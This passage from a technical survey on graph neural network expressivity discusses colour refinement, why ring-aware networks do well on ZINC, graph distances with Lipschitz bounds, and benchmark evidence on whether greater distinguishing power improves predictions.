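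If every graph in a collection has a different colouring, a large enough network can fit any labels, even random ones, so the limit cannot explain errors on that collection. The limit can still matter for molecules outside the collection, and the networks may fail for other reasons.

### Why ring-aware networks do better on ZINC

Networks with direct access to rings have much lower errors on ZINC than plain message-passing networks, but greater power to distinguish molecules cannot be the reason. Telling molecules apart is a much weaker requirement than predicting their properties. If every molecule has its own colouring, a lookup table from colourings to answers would fit the training data perfectly but be useless for a new molecule.

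The ZINC score includes a penalty for long rings. A network can apply it to unseen molecules if it has learned to recognise long rings, which is the hard part. The number of independent rings in a connected molecule is easy to find, since it is $m - n + 1$, where $m$ is the number of bonds and $n$ the number of atoms. Ring sizes are harder to find because a plain network has to infer them from walks that may or may not close.

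Message-passing networks may be able to infer ring counts. Kemper and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Pellizzoni and colleagues, which gives conditions on a family of graphs under which message passing can count patterns, and finds that many real graph collections meet them for short cycles. A network that receives ring counts, or has a node for every ring, has an advantage because it has less to learn, so a better result on the ZINC benchmark is weak evidence that a network needed to go beyond colour refinement.

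### Separated in theory, equal in practice

A graph neural network can give two graphs different outputs that are too close to be useful. For example, two rings of six nodes might each have two red nodes, opposite each other in one ring and adjacent in the other. Colour refinement separates the rings in the first round, because only the ring with adjacent red nodes has nodes that are neither red nor next to a red node.

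Now let red nodes start with 1 and the others with 0. Each layer replaces every node's value with the mean of its own and its two neighbours' values, and the readout takes the maximum.

| Layers | Red nodes opposite | Red nodes adjacent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.6667 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3333 | 0.5556 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.3333 | 0.3420 | 0.0087 |
| 30 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0000026 |
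| 50 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.0000000008 |

Each layer after the first multiplies the difference by 2/3. In exact arithmetic the network would always separate the rings. But 32-bit numbers near 1/3 are about 0.00000003 apart, so after 50 layers rounding erases the difference.

Theorists study such effects by replacing the yes-or-no question with a distance between graphs. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024), in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, build one from the trees that describe each node's surroundings. The distance between two trees is the difference between their root features plus the amount of change needed to turn one set of branches into the other. The distance between two graphs is the amount of change needed to turn one graph's trees into the other's.

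For trees of depth one, the distance between the two rings is 1/9. The best matching of their nodes leaves four of the six with one neighbour of the wrong colour. Each mismatch contributes 1/6, because a neighbour has weight $1/n$, and averaging over the six nodes gives $4/6 \cdot 1/6 = 1/9$. Deeper trees can only increase the distance.

Jan Böker and colleagues proved in 2023 that two graphs without node features are close in a distance of this type exactly when all message-passing networks give them close outputs. Rauchwerger and colleagues extended this to graphs with features, for layers that divide the sum over neighbours by the number of nodes in the graph. The theorem guarantees that some network separates distant graphs, but a particular network may still give them close outputs, as the averaging network does.

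Sverdlov asks for more from the architecture itself, namely constants $c$ and $C$, both greater than 0, with

$$c\,\rho(G,H) \;\le\; \|F(G) - F(H)\| \;\le\; C\,\rho(G,H)$$

for all graphs $G$ and $H$ up to a given size, where $\rho$ is the distance and $F$ the network. The upper bound keeps similar graphs similar, and the lower bound keeps different graphs apart. With the distance of 1/9 above, the averaging network with 50 layers cannot satisfy this for any $c$ larger than about 0.000000007.

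Sverdlov's network, FSW-GNN, achieves both bounds by replacing the sum over neighbours. For each of many directions, it projects the neighbours' vectors onto that direction, sorts the resulting numbers and records a frequency component of the sorted list. It reached 100% accuracy at every distance up to 15 in tests where a label had to travel across a clique with a path attached, or across a ring with extra edges. Standard layers lost the label at shorter distances. But the bounds do not ensure good predictions, since a small change in a molecule can greatly change its toxicity.

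### Does more distinguishing power improve predictions?

Distances between graphs also give a guarantee about new data. If every new graph is within a small distance $\delta$ of some training graph, a network that satisfies the upper bound produces outputs for the two that differ by at most $C\delta$. Rauchwerger and colleagues use this to bound the gap between training and test error without assuming anything about the distribution of the graphs or the number of weights. The bound depends on how many small regions are needed to cover all possible graphs. That number can be enormous, so the bound is of theoretical rather than practical use.

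Powerful networks can overfit a small training set. When Yu and colleagues trained FloydNet to count patterns in graphs, the training error soon fell to zero, but the error on new graphs remained between 0.005 and 0.01. Training on a larger set of 50,000 random graphs cut the error on new graphs to almost zero.

The same effect appeared on CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms that tests networks on larger inputs than those in training. With a fixed training set, FloydNet averaged 99.0% on the validation examples and 90.1% on the larger test examples. With an unlimited supply of new training examples, the figures were 99.9% and 96.6%. On one task, finding a word in a text, test accuracy rose from 27% to 99%. The comparison does not show how much the extra data would help weaker networks.

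Von Moos and colleagues tested more directly, on 26 collections, how useful distinguishing power is. They described each graph by a fixed list of numbers and passed it to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One version of the list contains the sum of the node features. Another imitates message passing without trained weights, by repeatedly adding up the features of each node's neighbours and recording the total over the graph each time. For the carbon skeleton of 3-methylpentane with a feature of 1 at every atom, the totals are 6, 10, 20 and 38, the numbers of walks with zero to three edges.

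Adding graph invariants to either list often improved the predictions, especially on QM9. But distinguishing power on BREC was a poor guide to accuracy. The four invariants that separate 292 BREC pairs helped less than the full set, which separates the same pairs. On BBBP (passage through the blood-brain barrier) and PCQM4Mv2 (a quantum property of molecules), the imitation of message passing predicted better than the plain sum, and adding the invariants barely improved it. On BACE, a collection of possible enzyme inhibitors, the plain sum did as well as everything combined.

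The combination of simple aggregation and invariants was not significantly worse than the best published method on three standard groups of benchmarks. On new tasks about the maximum flow through a network, it beat every published model by a wide margin. The structural information may have helped on these tasks, or the published models may have been poorly tuned.

According to Wang and Zhang, others have also found that common benchmarks do not consistently require or reward the more powerful networks. The training method also mattered in the BREC tests of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues, where teaching a network to ignore the particular values of its random identifiers improved its score in all four groups of graphs.

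### Larger graphs and different collections

Some of the clearest evidence on the effect of graph size comes from extra tests by Yu and colleagues, who trained networks on random graphs with 16 nodes and ran them on graphs with 160. The tasks were breadth-first search, depth-first search, finding shortest paths from a given node and finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all nodes at the lowest total edge weight. The table gives the percentage of nodes with the right answer.

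| Network | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Shortest paths | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN with edge features | 99.3 | 19.7 | 84.3 | 77.6 |
| PGN | 99.5 | 29.9 | 97.2 | 84.6 |
| RecGNN | 99.5 | 18.7 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| FloydNet | 100.0 | 60.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 |

Message passing can imitate breadth-first search step by step, and all the networks almost solve it. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before turning back, so each step depends on the entire history, and every network does badly. Performance here seems to depend more on how well an algorithm's steps match the network's than on the network's ability to separate graphs, although FloydNet is also the best on all four tasks.

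Per-node accuracy also makes the networks look better than they are. If errors were independent, GIN, at 99.3% per node, would get all 160 nodes right on only about a third of the graphs.

Von Moos and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from structure alone, which of two molecular collections a molecule came from. They matched the collections on the number of atoms, the number of bonds and the spread of degrees, so the classifier could not rely on these. Its accuracy was 58% for the HIV and PCBA collections, about 67% for several other pairs, and between 86% and 89% whenever one of the two was BACE, compared with 50% for guessing. The collections therefore differ in structure even when their molecules are equally large, which may partly explain why training on one collection transfers poorly to another.

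### Whether isomorphism is the right focus

Kemper and colleagues argue that research has focused too much on which graphs a network can separate. One reason is that trained networks lose information, a loss the paper measures with message passing complexity. Another is that each negative theorem rests on a single pair chosen from all possible graphs, whereas molecules, for example, are mostly planar and have small degrees.

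*The Isomorphism Trap* (2026) extends the criticism to tasks that label single nodes, such as sorting papers by subject. Two papers with different citation patterns can have the same subject, so a network often does not need to tell their surroundings apart. The paper also argues that nodes with equivalent structure may need different labels, but this only partly supports the criticism. If a symmetry of the graph exchanges two nodes and their features agree, no equivariant network can label them differently, and only more informative features help. If there is no such symmetry but colour refinement gives the nodes the same colour, a stronger network could help, so the limit set by colour refinement does matter.

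It is still useful to ask whether a network can distinguish non-isomorphic graphs. An impossibility theorem gives a certainty that a benchmark score cannot, and an average over thousands of molecules would hardly reveal a failure on one pair such as decalin and bicyclopentyl. Wang and Zhang add that tests on ordinary graphs can overstate a network's ability, because the network may predict a pattern from something correlated with that pattern. For example, GIN counted triangles fairly accurately on random graphs, probably by using the density of edges. Pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot distinguish rule out such shortcuts.

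Vasileiou and colleagues recommend choosing the tool to suit the question. They consider isomorphism tests and logic natural tools for the discrete structure that message passing can detect, and eigenvalues and eigenvectors better suited to smoothing, bottlenecks and stability.

For a new collection of graphs, von Moos and colleagues suggest first checking whether structure matters. They recommend training decision trees on the summed features, the simple aggregation, the invariants, and combinations of these. If adding the invariants to the features does not improve predictions, structure probably plays only a small role in the task, and a network that separates more graphs is unlikely to help.
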